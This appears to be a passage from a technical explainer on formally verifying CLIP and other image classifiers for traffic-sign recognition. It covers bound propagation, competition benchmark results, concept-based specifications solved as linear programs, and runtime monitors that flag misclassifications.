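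This certificate needs no random sampling and only 224 passes, far fewer than 100,000. Stored embeddings of the strips could also be reused with a new prompt list, as with the noisy copies. The difficulty is accuracy, because CLIP would have to recognise a sign from a strip less than a tenth of its width, which might show part of a red border and half a digit. Networks trained on such strips can learn to use these clues, but a zero-shot classifier has only prompts that describe the whole sign. Wider strips would show more of the sign, but a sticker would touch more of them. With strips 100 pixels wide, the same sticker can touch 121 of the 224, more than half, so no lead is large enough to guarantee the answer.

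## Can a formal verifier handle the whole network, from pixels to class?

A formal verifier analyses the network itself, without the noisy copies of an image that randomized smoothing needs, and tries to prove that every image in a given set gets the same class. This works for some networks with millions of weights. CLIP's image encoder is much harder to verify because it is large and uses operations that verifiers handle badly.

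The set is usually a box around one image, in which each colour value may move up or down by a fixed amount. If each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 image may move by one grey level, the box holds $3^{150{,}528}$ images. Running the network on all of them is impossible, so the verifier has to analyse the whole box at once.

### A network with two neurons

Take an invented network whose only input $x$ is the change in brightness of one pixel, between −1 and 1. It has two neurons and an output $m$, the margin of "stop" over "yield":

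$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad m = 1.5 - h_1 - h_2$$

The answer is "stop" as long as $m$ is positive. To prove that $m$ is positive for every $x$, a verifier starts with bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer. Both neurons output values between 0 and 1, so $m$ is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is too loose for a proof, but it isn't a counterexample either, because the two neurons can never both output 1.

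The verifier can then split the problem into two cases, using a method called branch-and-bound. If $x$ is zero or more, $h_2$ is 0 and $m$ is at least 0.5. If $x$ is zero or less, $h_1$ is 0 and $m$ is again at least 0.5. The two cases cover every $x$, so the proof is complete.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. In place of a fixed number, the verifier can bound each neuron by a straight line in $x$:

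$$h_1 \le \frac{1+x}{2}, \qquad h_2 \le \frac{1-x}{2}$$

The two lines add up to 1 for every $x$, so $m$ is at least 0.5. The leading tools compute linear bounds like these first and split only where the bounds are too loose. In a large network, splitting on $n$ neurons can produce $2^n$ cases.

A verifier is sound if every proof it reports is correct, and complete if it always finds a proof or a counterexample given enough time. In practice each case has a time limit. A case is verified if the verifier proves the property, falsified if it finds a counterexample, and timed out if it does neither within the limit. If the 1.5 in the example were 0.8, it would be falsified, since $x = 1$ would give a margin of −0.2.

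Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a reported proof is much harder to check. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs that others can check as a longer-term goal. In the main part of the competition, the tool NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although the network runs with rounded numbers, so a proof can fail for an image very close to the boundary between two classes.

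### Traffic signs in the verification competition

Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara proposed a VNN-COMP benchmark of three traffic-sign networks. The networks are binarized, with most of their numbers restricted to −1 and +1 to save memory and computation. They have 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters and were trained on labelled GTSRB images. Two classify about 95 and 96 per cent of German test signs correctly, and the third 82 per cent.

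The 45 cases combine three test images per network with five limits on how far each pixel value may move (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably in grey levels). Each tool had up to 480 seconds per case. No tool proved any of the cases, but three tools falsified some. α,β-CROWN, the overall winner of the 2026 competition, falsified 36. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI tool Claude Code, came second overall and falsified 22. PyRAT falsified one.

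Only 27 of the cases allow changes of more than 3, so at least nine of the 36 counterexamples involve changes of 3 or less. A network can therefore classify 95 per cent of signs correctly and still give a different answer after a change that a person would hardly see.

*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists many traffic-sign cases as proved, unlike the 2026 results. *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023) reports that four of the seven tools produced results on the benchmark in 2023. The difference may come from the choice of images or from stricter checking of counterexamples in 2026, so the absence of proofs in 2026 doesn't show that such proofs are impossible.

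Binarized networks are hard to verify with bound propagation. If the input to an ordinary ReLU neuron lies between −0.01 and 0.01, its output lies between 0 and 0.01. A binarized neuron can output only −1 or +1, and the same input range rules out neither.

### Why CLIP's image encoder is harder

The image encoder of a base-size CLIP, such as ViT-B/32, has twelve layers of width 768, with about $12 \times 12 \times 768^2$ or 85 million weights. That is nearly 50 times as many as the largest of the sign networks. The table compares three of the competition's benchmarks, with the results of α,β-CROWN:

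| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Cases | Proved | Falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binarized sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| VGG16, a convolutional network | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

A vision transformer has three operations that are harder to bound than the simple ones in VGG16, which are much like those in the two-neuron example. Size alone is not the obstacle, since VGG16 has more parameters than CLIP's base encoder and takes images of the same size. Some of the 18 VGG16 cases are also easier because they change only a single pixel.

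The first difficulty is the product of two varying quantities. A transformer turns each patch of the image into a vector, called a token. Its attention layers score every pair of tokens with a dot product of two vectors that both depend on the image. If $a$ and $b$ each lie between −1 and 1, a verifier that bounds them separately can prove only that $ab$ lies between −1 and 1. If $a$ and $b$ are always equal, $ab$ is never negative, but the separate bounds don't record that they are equal. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) identifies these products and the softmax as the new difficulties in verifying transformers.

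The softmax then turns these scores into weights. ViT-B/32 has 50 tokens, so if every score can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, each weight can range from 0.003 to 0.13. The 50 upper bounds add up to about 6.5, but the weights must add up to 1, so a verifier that treats the weights separately allows combinations that can never occur.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) remove this slack in *Vertex-Softmax*. They prove that the worst case always puts every score at either the top or the bottom of its range. Once the tokens are ordered by their effect on the margin, a verifier needs to check only 51 such combinations for 50 tokens, instead of $2^{50}$. On a small model that tells handwritten zeros from ones, with 49 tokens and pixel changes of up to 0.03, their method raised the share of images with a proof from 46.5 to 92.5 per cent. With all ten digits, 16 tokens and changes of up to 0.02,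 the share rose only from 3.3 to 12.9 per cent. The method still ignores any links between the scores, so its bound on each softmax is exact only when they can vary independently.

The third operation is layer normalisation, which divides each token by the spread of its own values. This divisor changes with the image, and if its lower bound is close to zero, the bounds on the result become very wide. The small vision transformers in the competition avoid the problem by using batch normalisation, whose divisors are fixed after training. CLIP uses layer normalisation, so a verifier would have to handle this division or work on an altered model.

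The zero-shot parts of CLIP add little difficulty. If the prompts are fixed, the verifier can ignore the text encoder. It can also skip the final division of the image embedding by its length, because this never changes which class scores highest.

### How far vision transformers have got

The competition's two small vision transformers have two or three layers and three attention heads. They sort 32 by 32 pixel images into ten classes and get about 60 per cent right. Each case allows every colour value to change by one grey level. CLIP's base encoder has more than 1,100 times as many parameters as the larger one and about 50 times as many input values.

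On these 200 cases, α,β-CROWN found 123 proofs, and the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may fail to expose tools that wrongly report proofs, because it leaves out images for which an attack found a counterexample. On other benchmarks, ten of ACT's answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, so its perfect score here needs confirmation.

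Recent progress has come partly from faster splitting. In the two-neuron example, assuming that $h_1$ is active means that $x$ is at least 0, so $h_2$ must be 0. In a large network, recomputing every bound after each split takes too long, so tools often keep the old bounds for the inner layers. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses the assumption behind each split to cut away the part of the input box that contradicts it, then updates the inner bounds from the smaller box. (The "clip" in the name refers to this cutting, not to OpenAI's model.) In one of the paper's examples, the update takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for a full recomputation.

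On a benchmark for a flight controller, the method cut the number of subproblems from 142 million to 5 million. On the small vision transformers, the average time per proof fell from 22 to 11 seconds, but the share of cases proved rose only from 59 to 61 per cent. Most of the remaining cases evidently need tighter bounds or far more time. The benchmark leaves out the easiest images, so the tools could handle a larger share of ordinary images.

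### A stop sign in fog

A faster verifier would still need a precise description of the images to check, and bounds on single pixels describe most road conditions badly. A simple model of fog blends each pixel value $v$ with a uniform grey $g$:

$$v' = (1-t)\,v + t\,g$$

With a fog density $t$ of 0.3 and a grey level of 200, a black pixel brightens by 60 grey levels and a white one darkens by about 17. Even the tightest box around all the images from clear to foggy lets each pixel have a different amount of fog, so it contains many speckled images that fog would not produce. Since changes of a single grey level can make CLIP misclassify an image, a verifier would very probably find a counterexample in this box that has nothing to do with fog.

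A better way is to make the fog formula the first layer of the network. The only input is then $t$, and the verifier can divide the range from 0 to 0.3 into many short pieces. Some VNN-COMP benchmarks already take this approach, with only a few inputs. In one, a generator turns five numbers into a camera picture of a vehicle at a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance. These models have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, and some contain vision transformers. The two best tools each decided 20 of the 21 cases, proving eight and finding counterexamples for 12.

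Such a proof covers only the images that the formula or generator can produce. Real fog thickens with distance and scatters headlamp light, and the formula above leaves out both effects. Tests on real photographs are still needed to check whether the fog model is good enough.

### Translating plain-language requirements

Someone also has to turn a requirement into such a mathematical description, which takes expertise. Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, automate this step for requirements such as "the bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded". It works as follows:

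1. A language model (Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini) extracts the object, "beak", and the operation, "remove".
2. Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description, draws a box around the beak in the image.
3. The user approves or rejects the box.
4. A program writes a query that lets only the pixels in the box vary, and passes it to an existing verifier.

The team tested the translation on a dataset of bird photographs and a table of bank customers, judging the results by hand. The language models identified the object or attribute correctly in 85 to 98 per cent of requests and the operation in 95 to 100 per cent. Finding the object in the photograph was much harder, and the best single setting of Grounding DINO succeeded in only 55 per cent of cases. At least one setting was right in 83 per cent, but a user would have to pick it out. The paper shows a counterexample from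 a complete run but doesn't report how many queries the verifier proved or falsified.

For a traffic sign, the same procedure could express "the stop sign is recognised even if something covers the letter O". It could not express fog, because the image version supports only nine operations, such as removing an object, adding noise or lowering the contrast. Fog does more than lower the contrast, so a proof about contrast would not cover it.

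No part of the procedure proves that the query matches the request. If Grounding DINO marks the wing instead of the beak and the user doesn't notice, the verifier can return a valid proof about the wing. Even when the box is right, the query can be weaker than the request, because it requires only that the classifier's answer stay the same, not that it be correct. The bird classifier in these tests gets the species wrong in about one photograph in four, and a proof would not reveal these errors.

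## Can one prove that the classifier decides for the right reasons?

A proof that small pixel changes don't alter a classifier's answer doesn't show what the answer depends on. A classifier could recognise trucks by the road beneath them and still pass. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, therefore check statements about content, such as "whenever the model predicts a truck, its embedding of the image matches wheels better than ears". They work on embeddings, which avoids most of the difficulties of verification from pixels. But for CLIP they found a counterexample in every case, and even a successful proof would show less than "right reasons" suggests.

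### A language for statements about concepts

The team's specification language, Con_spec, describes images through concepts, which are properties that one can put into words, such as "wheels", "metallic" or "ears". It has two basic statements:

- $\text{predict}(\text{truck})$ is true of an image if the classifier labels it a truck.
- $\text{wheels} > \text{ears}$ is true if "wheels" is more strongly present in the image than "ears". Mangal and colleagues call this a strength predicate.

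Users join these with "and", "or" and "not", which also gives them "if … then". A typical specification is

$$\text{predict}(\text{truck}) \Rightarrow \text{wheels} > \text{ears}$$

Specifications can also use the concepts in an image to restrict its class. For example, if an image has wheels and is metallic but has no ears, the classifier must answer "truck" or "car". An image "has" a concept if that concept is stronger than every other concept on a list. In practice, the list contains only concepts irrelevant to the image.

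The language compares concepts with each other, so nobody has to choose a cosine similarity above which wheels count as present. But "wheels > ears" can be true of a picture that shows neither.

A specification holds if it is true for every input in a stated scope. The scope can be all possible images, a region around some of them, or a set of test images, in which case the check is ordinary testing.

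### From captions to a linear program

Concept vectors come from captions, just as the class vectors of a zero-shot head do. Mangal and colleagues insert each concept into about 70 templates, such as "a photo containing a … object", embed the captions and average the results. Nobody has to label images with their concepts. Let $q_A$ be the average for concept $A$, divided by its length, and let $z$ here be the image embedding before the program divides it by its length. Then "$A > B$" means

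$$\frac{q_A \cdot z}{\lVert z \rVert} > \frac{q_B \cdot z}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

The length $\lVert z \rVert$ is the square root of a sum of squares, so neither side is linear in $z$. But the length is positive and the same on both sides, so it cancels. The same happens when the zero-shot head compares two classes. A counterexample to the truck specification is therefore any $z$ that satisfies

$$l_i \le z_i \le u_i \ \text{ for each number } i \text{ in the embedding}$$

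$$(w_{\text{truck}} - w_k) \cdot z > 0 \ \text{ for every other class } k$$

$$(q_{\text{ears}} - q_{\text{wheels}}) \cdot z \ge 0$$

The top line describes the scope, a box with a lower and an upper limit for each number. Every condition is linear, so a standard linear programming solver can either find such a $z$ or show that none exists. Each check took at most a few seconds. The solver can also find the $z$ where ears outweigh wheels by the most, and the team reports this margin as the violation.

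An invented example with three numbers shows how the scope decides the outcome. Suppose $q_{\text{wheels}} - q_{\text{ears}}$ is (0.3, −0.1, 0.2), and the box has its centre at (0.5, 0.1, 0.2). The score at the centre is 0.15 − 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.18. If each number may move by up to $r$, the score falls furthest when the first and last numbers drop by $r$ and the middle one rises by $r$:

$$0.18 - (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2)\,r = 0.18 - 0.6\,r$$

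With a half-width $r$ of 0.2, the smallest score in the box is 0.06, so wheels outweigh ears everywhere in it. With $r$ at 0.4, the smallest score is −0.06, at the corner (0.1, 0.5, −0.2), so the proof fails.

This calculation leaves out the classifier's prediction. Suppose the classifier answers "truck" only if the last number exceeds the middle one. The corner then no longer counts, because the classifier would not call it a truck. Among the points in the wider box that it would call trucks, the score never falls below 0.01, so the specification holds at 0.4.

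In a real model, the prediction helps much less. Without a box, the truck specification can hold for every $z$ only if $q_{\text{wheels}} - q_{\text{ears}}$ is a weighted sum of the differences $w_{\text{truck}} - w_k$, with no negative weights. Ten classes give only nine such differences in a space of 512 dimensions, so a concept direction will almost never be exactly such a sum. A proof therefore depends on the choice of box. A box that surrounds the zero vector doesn't help, because any counterexample can be scaled down until it fits inside the box and will still be a counterexample.

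### Results on ten everyday classes

Mangal and colleagues tested the method on RIVAL10, a dataset of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, including trucks, cars, ships, cats and frogs. Human annotators labelled each image for 18 attributes. The team treated an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70 per cent of the class's training images had it. Trucks had six relevant attributes (wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text) and 12 irrelevant ones. Pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gave 6 × 12 = 72 strength predicates for trucks, and the ten classes together gave 522.

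CLIP ViT-B/16 labels 98.79 per cent of the test images correctly with prompts alone, so this task is much easier for it than German traffic signs. The team first measured how often each predicate was true on test images of its class. For trucks, the rates were consistently high, except for predicates involving "text". The team then tried to prove only predicates that held on more than 95 per cent of training images.

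To set the scope, they computed the mean and standard deviation of each of the 512 numbers over a class's training images, then drew a box extending 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations from the mean in each direction. The solver found a counterexample in every case, and the violation grew from about 0.3 in the smallest boxes to about 6 in the largest.

The solver works with embeddings of any length, so the violation is the difference in cosine multiplied by the length of $z$. It can therefore reach 6, even though two cosines differ by at most 2. Some of the growth may come from longer vectors in the larger boxes. If the violation grows steadily with the width, as the score falls in the three-number example, then from these two figures, proofs would succeed only below a half-width of about 0.16 standard deviations.

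Mangal and colleagues suggest that the counterexamples come either from a fault in CLIP or from boxes that include too much. They propose a softer specification that allows small violations.

### A second network, seen through CLIP

The team also applied the method to a ResNet18, an ordinary network trained on labelled images, which classifies 96.73 per cent of the test images correctly. Because it has no text encoder, they fitted a linear map plus a constant that turns its embeddings into approximate CLIP embeddings, so that the concept vectors could be used.

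The map from ResNet18's embeddings to CLIP's has a mean squared error of 0.963 and an $R^2$ of 0.786 on test images, so it fails to reproduce about a fifth of the variation in CLIP's embeddings. In one example, ResNet18 misclassifies a plane as a ship. CLIP classifies the photograph correctly, but it classifies the converted ResNet18 embedding as a ship. A proof about converted embeddings therefore applies to ResNet18 and the map together, and the concept scores can differ from those CLIP would give the photograph.

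The solver again found violations. For each class, the widest box ran from the lowest to the highest value of each number among the images that ResNet18 assigned to the class. A box around only the correctly classified images had smaller violations, and boxes around subsets with similar neuron activity had smaller ones still. Because these narrower boxes lie inside the widest one, their largest violation could not have been larger than the widest box's, whatever concepts the model relies on. Mangal and colleagues nonetheless take the smaller violations as a sign that the model relies more on suitable concepts when it is right.

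Three of the 21 narrowest boxes for trucks and cars had no violation of any specification, but each of those three contained only one embedding. The team concludes that the properties hold only in small regions, much like robustness proofs around a single image.

### Why a box fits embeddings badly

Inside a box, all 512 numbers can move at once in whichever direction lowers the score. In real images their deviations partly cancel. If the numbers vary independently with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the score for a direction $a$ has a standard deviation of

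$$\sigma \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i a_i^2}$$

but in a box with a half-width of $\gamma$ standard deviations, it can fall by

$$\gamma\,\sigma \textstyle\sum_i |a_i|$$

For a random direction in 512 dimensions, $\sum_i |a_i|$ is about 18 times $\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}$. The table applies this to the three boxes, and also gives the number of values that a typical embedding would have outside each box if every value followed a normal distribution:

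| Half-width of the box, in standard deviations | Possible fall in a concept score, in the score's own standard deviations | Values of a typical embedding outside the box, out of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 411 |
| 1 | 18 | 162 |
| 2 | 36 | 23 |

A predicate that holds on 95 per cent of images has an average score only about 1.6 standard deviations above zero. Even the smallest box allows the score to fall by 4.5 standard deviations, so counterexamples were likely even if CLIP had no fault. This calculation treats embedding values as independent and normally distributed, which real ones are not, but the gap between 1.6 and 4.5 is large enough that this hardly matters.

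The boxes also exclude most real images. A typical embedding falls outside the widest box in about 23 of its 512 values, and one such value is enough to exclude it. To support their choice of scope, Mangal and colleagues used a diffusion model to generate pictures from the class means. The pictures for "car" had recognisable car features, which is some evidence about the centres of the boxes but not about their corners.

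Tightening the region has limited value. The tightest convex region consists of the known embeddings and all their weighted averages. If wheels score higher than ears at each known embedding, they also do so at every average. Testing the known images one by one would therefore be enough to prove the property for the whole region, but a new photograph's embedding could still fall outside it.

### What a successful proof would establish

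Suppose the solver had shown that the truck specification has no counterexample in some box. Every embedding in the box that CLIP labels a truck would then have a higher cosine with the vector for "wheels" than with the vector for "ears". This would be an exact result about infinitely many vectors, but proving that CLIP decides for the right reasons would require three further steps.

One problem is that a concept vector may not match the meaning of its word. The concept vectors come from the model under examination, so a fault in its text encoder can affect both the classes and the concepts. If captions often mention trucks and wheels together, the vector for "wheels" may resemble the one for "truck". The specification could then hold even for a photograph with no visible wheels.

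Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs are sound only relative to the concept vectors. They respond by validating the vectors statistically and leaving out concepts that CLIP represents poorly. This is reasonable, because any formal statement about "wheels" needs some link between the word and pictures. But it makes the overall assurance statistical, even if the final proof is exact. The tests on RIVAL10 also do not resolve the resemblance problem, since most truck photographs show wheels. Photographs of trucks with hidden wheels, and of wheels without a truck, would be a better test.

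There is also no proof that the next photograph of a truck will have an embedding inside the box. Mangal and colleagues prove that a specification holds for a set of images exactly when it holds for the set of their embeddings, but nobody knows the exact set of embeddings that photographs of trucks can produce. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls the general problem the "embedding gap". Users want guarantees about objects in the world, while verifiers prove properties of vectors that often have no direct interpretation.

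The word "reasons" also implies a cause, and a strength predicate does not test for one. The zero-shot head compares the image with the class vectors and never uses the vector for "wheels". To find out whether wheels matter, one can remove them from the embedding and see whether the answer changes. For a concept vector $q$ of length 1, the simplest way is to replace $z$ with $z - (q \cdot z)\,q$, which has a dot product of zero with $q$. The lead of "truck" over "car" then shrinks by

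$$(q \cdot z)\,\bigl((w_{\text{truck}} - w_{\text{car}}) \cdot q\bigr)$$

As an invented example, suppose the lead is 0.03, "wheels" has a cosine of 0.25 with the image, and $(w_{\text{truck}} - w_{\text{car}}) \cdot q$ is only 0.02 because both vehicles have wheels. Removing wheels lowers the lead by only 0.005, so the answer stays "truck". Wheels therefore did not decide between truck and car, even though the predicate "wheels > ears" may well be true of this image.

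Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, apply this idea to sets of concepts. They search for the smallest sets whose removal changes the answer, and the smallest that preserve the answer when all other concepts are removed. One of their removal methods leaves the scores of the remaining concepts unchanged. They first subtract the average embedding from images and concepts to correct for the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings. Without this step, constant offsets like those described earlier could affect strength predicates too.

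They tested five classifiers, including zero-shot CLIP, on everyday objects and satellite images. CLIP generally had the largest share of explanations made up of relevant concepts, as judged by Gemini 3 Pro. But one of its most common explanations for correctly recognised ships combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage", and "fairy" was one of the most common for fields of annual crops. This could mean that CLIP relies on something odd, or that the vector for "sausage" captures something other than sausages. The method examines individual images, so it guarantees nothing about a region of embeddings.

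### Two specifications for traffic signs

Signs suit this kind of specification better than trucks do, because regulations fix their appearance. *Accelerating Road Sign Ground Truth Construction with Knowledge Graph and Machine Learning* (2020) describes each sign by its shape, colour, text and icons. In the United States, a stop sign is an octagon and a yield sign a triangle pointing down, and the German signs have the same shapes. In Con_spec, this gives

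$$\text{predict}(\text{stop}) \Rightarrow \text{octagonal} > \text{triangular}$$

$$\text{predict}(\text{yield}) \Rightarrow \text{triangular} > \text{octagonal}$$

Both depend on the single vector $q_{\text{octagonal}} - q_{\text{triangular}}$. Embeddings labelled "stop" must have a positive dot product with this vector, and those labelled "yield" a negative one.

Before anyone runs a solver, they would have to show through tests that this vector responds to shape. *Forgotten Polygons* (Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2025) gives reason for caution. It examined the image encoders of open-source generative models using 2,000 drawn images of regular polygons. Triangles and squares formed clear clusters, but hexagons, heptagons and octagons overlapped. In one encoder, 99.1 per cent of a triangle's 20 nearest neighbours were triangles, but 41.1 per cent of a heptagon's were heptagons.

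Tests on CLIP support this. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) finds that CLIP's most common shape error is confusing pentagons with hexagons. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) concludes that CLIP's embeddings lack full information about shape.

Triangles are distinctive, so "octagonal > triangular" has a fair chance of working. "Octagonal > round" would be more useful for separating a stop sign from a no-entry sign, but a blurred octagon looks much like a circle.

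Photographs of real signs cannot show whether the vector for "octagonal" responds to the shape or to the word "STOP", because the two always occur together. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) separates them with 7,227 artificial images that combine the shapes, colours and symbols of GTSRB at random, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign. A validation could measure how often "octagonal" outweighs "triangular" on octagons with every kind of symbol, and how often the reverse is true on triangles, including those with the word "STOP". The same test would then have to succeed on real signs, with results counted per physical sign.

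Even valid vectors would leave many dangerous errors undetected. The signs for 30 and 80 have the same shape and colours, so a classifier could label every 80 sign as a 30 and still satisfy a specification about shape. The specification therefore has to mention the number. This may be difficult, because "text" was the concept that worked badly on trucks, though reading a large number may be easier than noticing lettering on a vehicle.

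### Checking concepts during operation

Mangal and colleagues suggest checking specifications while the system runs. The program then evaluates each predicate on the embedding of the actual image, so it doesn't need a box. If the concept vectors are stored, each predicate takes two dot products to check. Suppose CLIP labels a yield sign "stop", but the image embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.24 with "triangular" and 0.22 with "octagonal". This label violates the stop specification, so the car can treat the sign as unread.

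Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, tested a more elaborate version on the same ResNet18 and RIVAL10. Their program evaluates 324 predicates on each new image and compares the resulting true/false pattern with the typical patterns of correct and faulty answers for the predicted class. It raises a warning if the image's pattern is closer to the faulty one.

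It detected 68 to 74 per cent of the images altered by three types of attack, with computed changes of up to eight grey levels per value, and gave false warnings on 5 to 21 per cent of unaltered images. The team built the faulty patterns from the same types of attack, so the detection rate for an unfamiliar attack could be lower.

The check was much weaker on ordinary mistakes, catching 16.3 per cent of them overall. It also raised false warnings on 4.9 per cent of correct answers. ResNet18 makes about 33 mistakes in 1,000 images. The check would catch about five of them and also flag about 47 correct answers, so roughly nine in ten warnings would be false. Hu and colleagues report detection rates of 50 to 100 per cent for individual classes, but the evaluation had only about 41 misclassified images, or about four per class. Those rates also cannot average to 16.3 per cent, so the overall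 figure must come from a different calculation.

Running CLIP as a second classifier would have worked far better here. CLIP correctly labelled 145 of the 163 test images that ResNet18 got wrong, so comparing the two answers would have exposed at least 89 per cent of the mistakes. Hu and colleagues consider CLIP too slow for this. On signs, frequent disagreement between the two classifiers would be a larger obstacle, as with Multi-Shield. The version of CLIP that Hu and colleagues used was also only 14.8 per cent accurate on images with altered brightness.

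In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) tried to predict CLIP's mistakes without using concepts. Their tool learns rules about the activity inside a network, such as "if this value is above −1.8 and that one is below 3.9, the answer is correct". They applied it to CLIP ViT-L/14 on photographs of cars and trucks.

The best rule for identifying correct answers made no errors on the training images. On the test images, 67 per cent of the answers it marked as correct were correct. The published rates imply that the test set had 100 correct and 49 wrong answers, so marking every answer as correct would also have been right 67 per cent of the time. The best rule for identifying wrong answers found only four of the 49.

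A car's camera records the same sign in many frames, and *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) extends such checks to behaviour over time. Its specifications limit the distance between each observed embedding and a target embedding that represents a situation. As with a concept vector, someone has to validate the choice of target by checking that embeddings close to it correspond to that situation.

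When CLIP both classifies the sign and scores the concepts used to check the answer, a bad embedding can make both the answer and the check wrong. If blur moves a yield sign's embedding towards "stop", it may also move it towards "octagonal". Components trained to recognise shape and colour can be used instead. *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) adds learned shape and colour features to an unchanged CLIP encoder, but it derives them from CLIP's image embedding, so a bad embedding can still corrupt both these features and the classification.

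*What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) tested trained concept models on signs from the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset. The paper gives each sign a code combining its shape, border colour, background colour, pictogram and text, and leaves 49 of the 244 codes out of training. On signs with familiar codes, every model certified 94 to 97 per cent of its readings, and about 1 per cent of those were wrong. On unfamiliar codes, a model that learned all the concepts jointly certified 42 per cent of its readings, and 99.8 per cent of those were wrong. This is probably because it had learned which features usually occur together and read the new signs as familiar ones.

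The paper's system uses one reader for the frame of the sign and another for its content, and the content reader receives only greyscale images. When the researchers gave the content reader colour images, the error rate among certified signs with unfamiliar codes rose to 81.4 per cent. The two versions also differed in how the researchers altered the training images, so colour may not be the only cause.
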